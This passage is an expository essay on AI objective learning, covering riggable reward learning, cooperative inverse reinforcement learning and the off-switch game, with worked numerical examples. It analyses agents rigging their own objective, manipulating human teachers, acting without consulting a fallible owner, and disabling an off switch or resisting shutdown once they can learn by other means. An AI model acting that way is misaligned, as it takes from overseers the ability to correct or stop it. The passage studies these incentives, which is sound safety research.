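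A reader of the original post traced the sophisticated version to the definition of a possible world. For Armstrong, a world contains only what actually happens, so an agent that doesn't ask is in a different world from one that does. The reader suggested that a world should also specify what would happen under each of the agent's strategies, including what the programmer would say if asked. Fallenstein and Stiennon define worlds this way and assume that the world alone determines which hypothesis is true. These modelling assumptions prevent their agent from making either mistake.

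### Rigging the answer

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of such failures. It calls a learning process "uninfluenceable" if the agent learns its reward function from facts about its environment that its actions can't change. A process is "unriggable" if the agent's actions can't change the probability-weighted average of the reward functions it might learn. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable.

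In Armstrong and colleagues' main example, a child chooses between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor by asking one parent, whose answer settles the question. The banker function gives a reward of 10 whatever the child does, and the doctor function gives 1. If the parents are sure to agree, the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can rig it by choosing whom to ask. If 1 is then subtracted from both functions when the child asks the mother, the child still asks her, for a reward of 9 instead of 1, although asking the father would give a higher reward under either function.

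The banker and doctor functions describe the same preferences. Each is higher by 1 if the child asks the father, and the banker function is always 9 higher than the doctor function. This constant alone explains the child's choice, because the child asks the father if we subtract 9 from the banker function.

Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents in a small simulated grid. Collecting money earns 10 under the banker function, collecting a stethoscope earns 1 under the doctor function, and each step costs 0.1. The agent assigns each function a probability of 0.5 until it reaches a parent and hears an answer. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent learned to go straight for the money without asking. It expected this to score 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, but the score under the doctor function was −0.1. Asking the nearer parent and then fetching the stethoscope would have scored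 0.7. This behavior depends on the scales, since the agent would have asked if the money had been worth less than 1.6.

When the mother was certain to say "banker", the agent walked over to ask her before collecting the money and scored 9.5, compared with 9.9 for going straight to the money. A second agent avoided both errors. Its objective was whatever the mother would have said if the agent had followed a fixed default policy of going to ask her. The agent's actual actions can't change what she would have said, so it gains nothing by seeking or avoiding an answer it can already predict.

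Sometimes no choice of units or zero points would help. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent receives 1 if its own side wins and 0 otherwise. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. The reward is equally likely to favour white or black either way, so the process is unriggable. Both reward functions also already run from 0 to 1. But the agent still reverses the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

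An unriggable process does rule out the child's kind of mistake. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with such a process never chooses a policy that is certain to do worse than some alternative on every reward function it might learn. With two hypotheses, this remains true if we change their units or zero points. A riggable process, by contrast, always leads to such a choice under some relabelling of the reward functions. They add that a process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it is running. Fallenstein and Stiennon's assumption that the agent can't affect which hypothesis is true is therefore hard to satisfy for a system that takes instructions from people.

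### A reward function with an unknown parameter

The best-known model of a machine that learns its objective from a person satisfies that assumption. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ is a parameter that describes what the human wants. The human knows θ from the start, while the robot has only a prior over it. Since θ never changes, the robot can't influence its objective, and adding a constant to the reward for any value of θ doesn't change which policies are best.

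They also use paperclips and staples as an example. If there are p paperclips and q staples, the reward is

θp + (1 − θ)q,

where θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The human makes two items of her choice while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. It has no further chance to learn, so it maximises the reward for the average value of θ, just as the agent with the sealed box maximises a single averaged function. For instance, if the human makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/3, a robot that sees two staples acts as if θ were 1/6 and makes 90 more.

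Because both players want the same thing, the human has a reason to teach the robot. If she considered only her own two items, she would make one of each only when θ was exactly 0.5. Suppose θ is 0.49. One of each is then worth 0.02 less than two staples, but it leads the robot to make 50 of each, worth 50, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9.

The reward formula sets a scale for every value of θ, because one paperclip and one staple are always worth 1 together. If we divide the reward by θ, a paperclip is always worth 1 and a staple is worth (1 − θ)/θ, which describes the same preferences for every θ above zero. But the average value of a staple is now infinite under the robot's prior, because a staple's value grows without bound as θ approaches zero. The table compares the two versions, assuming the human makes one of each when θ is between 1/3 and 2/3.

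| What the robot has seen | Value of a staple in paperclips, original reward | Same, reward divided by θ | What the robot makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | Infinite | 50 of each (original) or 90 staples (rescaled) |
| Two staples | 5 | Infinite | 90 staples |
| One of each | 1 | 1.08 | 50 of each |
| Two paperclips | 0.2 | 0.22 | 90 paperclips |

The choice of scale changes what the robot does only if it has seen nothing. The human's incentive to teach doesn't depend on the scale, because she knows θ, and multiplying the rewards for that value by a positive number doesn't change which of her actions is best, given how the robot responds.

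An online exchange, *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning*, concerns whether a robot of this kind would try to manipulate the human. One participant doubted that anyone could write a sensible implementation that did so. The exchange includes a way to avoid the naive version of Cake or Death, which is to give the robot the single utility function

w = I_u · u + I_v · v,

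where the indicators I_u and I_v sum to 1 and specify which objective is correct. The details of the learning are then in the definitions of the indicators. If the robot can affect them, it can still influence its objective, and the units and zero points chosen for u and v give it a reason to push in one direction.

### The off switch

A related model by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asks when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can carry out an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. The action has a utility of U for her, which the robot doesn't know, and switching off has a utility of 0. If she is rational, she allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when it is negative. Proposing the action then beats the better of the robot's other options by whichever of these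 is smaller:

- the probability that U is positive, times its average size when it is
- the probability that U is negative, times its average size when it is.

Neither amount can be negative, so the robot never loses by deferring. If U could have either sign, it strictly gains.

Suppose the agent has ten paperclips and could melt them down to make ten staples. Doing so has a utility of −1 if paperclips matter and k if staples do, and the agent gives each a credence of 0.5. With a rational owner, the expected utility is 0.5k for proposing the plan, 0.5k − 0.5 for melting the paperclips at once, and 0 for switching off. Proposing is best for every positive k, so the case for deferring to a rational human doesn't depend on the scales, provided that deferring itself loses no utility.

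The scales matter if the owner makes mistakes. Suppose she decides correctly with probability r, whichever hypothesis is true. Proposing is then worth 0.5rk − 0.5(1 − r), which is better than both alternatives only if k lies between (1 − r)/r and r/(1 − r). If she is right 80 per cent of the time, k must be between 1/4 and 4, so an agent with equal credences and a k of 5 melts the paperclips without consulting her. For any credences, the corresponding condition at that accuracy is that the staple loudness lies between 0.2 and 0.8.

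Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead use the exponential rule, under which the human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. She allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β makes her more prone to error. If β and k are both 1, she is right 73 per cent of the time on either hypothesis. If we raised k to 9 and she remained 73 per cent reliable, proposing would be worth 3.2 and acting at once 4, so the agent would act. Under the exponential rule, she almost never blocks an action worth 9, so proposing is worth 4.4 and the agent defers. The result depends on whether a larger scale implies that the human chooses more carefully, which we can't learn from her behaviour.

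When the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is

σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C).

Here π′(U) is the rate at which the human's probability of allowing the action rises with U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that more uncertainty about U gives the robot a stronger incentive to keep its off switch. But σ measures the spread of U, which depends on the scales of the utility functions as well as the credences in them. In the melting example, raising k from 1 to 9 raises the standard deviation of U from 1 to 5 and its mean from 0 to 4, while both credences stay at 0.5.

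They don't recommend making a robot as uncertain as possible. A robot that is overconfident about utilities is hard to correct, but an underconfident one is of little use. A robot also shouldn't defer to everyone. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch, because the car has little doubt about what to do and the child is likely to choose badly.

Later analyses also assume that the robot is uncertain about a number with a definite size. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), nature moves first by choosing the action's utility, and the robot's belief about that utility again follows a normal distribution. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human communicates her preferences and the robot uses them to estimate her utilities. If she is fully rational, the robot never disables its switch. If she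 isn't, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her utilities, and even then it may disable the switch. In the melting example, likewise, an agent certain of either hypothesis has a loudness of 0 or 1, which is outside the range in which it defers to an owner who makes mistakes.

### When the agent has other ways to learn

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note an important limitation of their game: the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Suppose our agent could disable the switch, learn the truth in some other way without losing any utility, and then decide whether to melt the paperclips. That option is worth 0.5k. Deferring to an owner who is right 80 per cent of the time is worth only 0.4k − 0.1, which is less for every positive k, so no choice of scales would make the agent prefer to defer.

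Critics of using uncertainty to keep machines under control argue that once an agent has learned all it can, it has no more reason to defer and will act on the average of the remaining hypotheses, like the agent with the sealed box. If it foresees this, it may resist being switched off even before it has finished learning. Defenders reply that if the agent's prior gives some probability to people's true preferences and the agent reasons well, its final objective should be close to what people want. They think the real difficulty is finding such a prior.

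The scales make it harder for an agent to learn its objective when no observation could tell two hypotheses about that objective apart. The agent will go on averaging the hypotheses, so the scales will be a permanent part of its objective. If evidence can tell them apart, a poor choice of scales does harm only before that evidence arrives.
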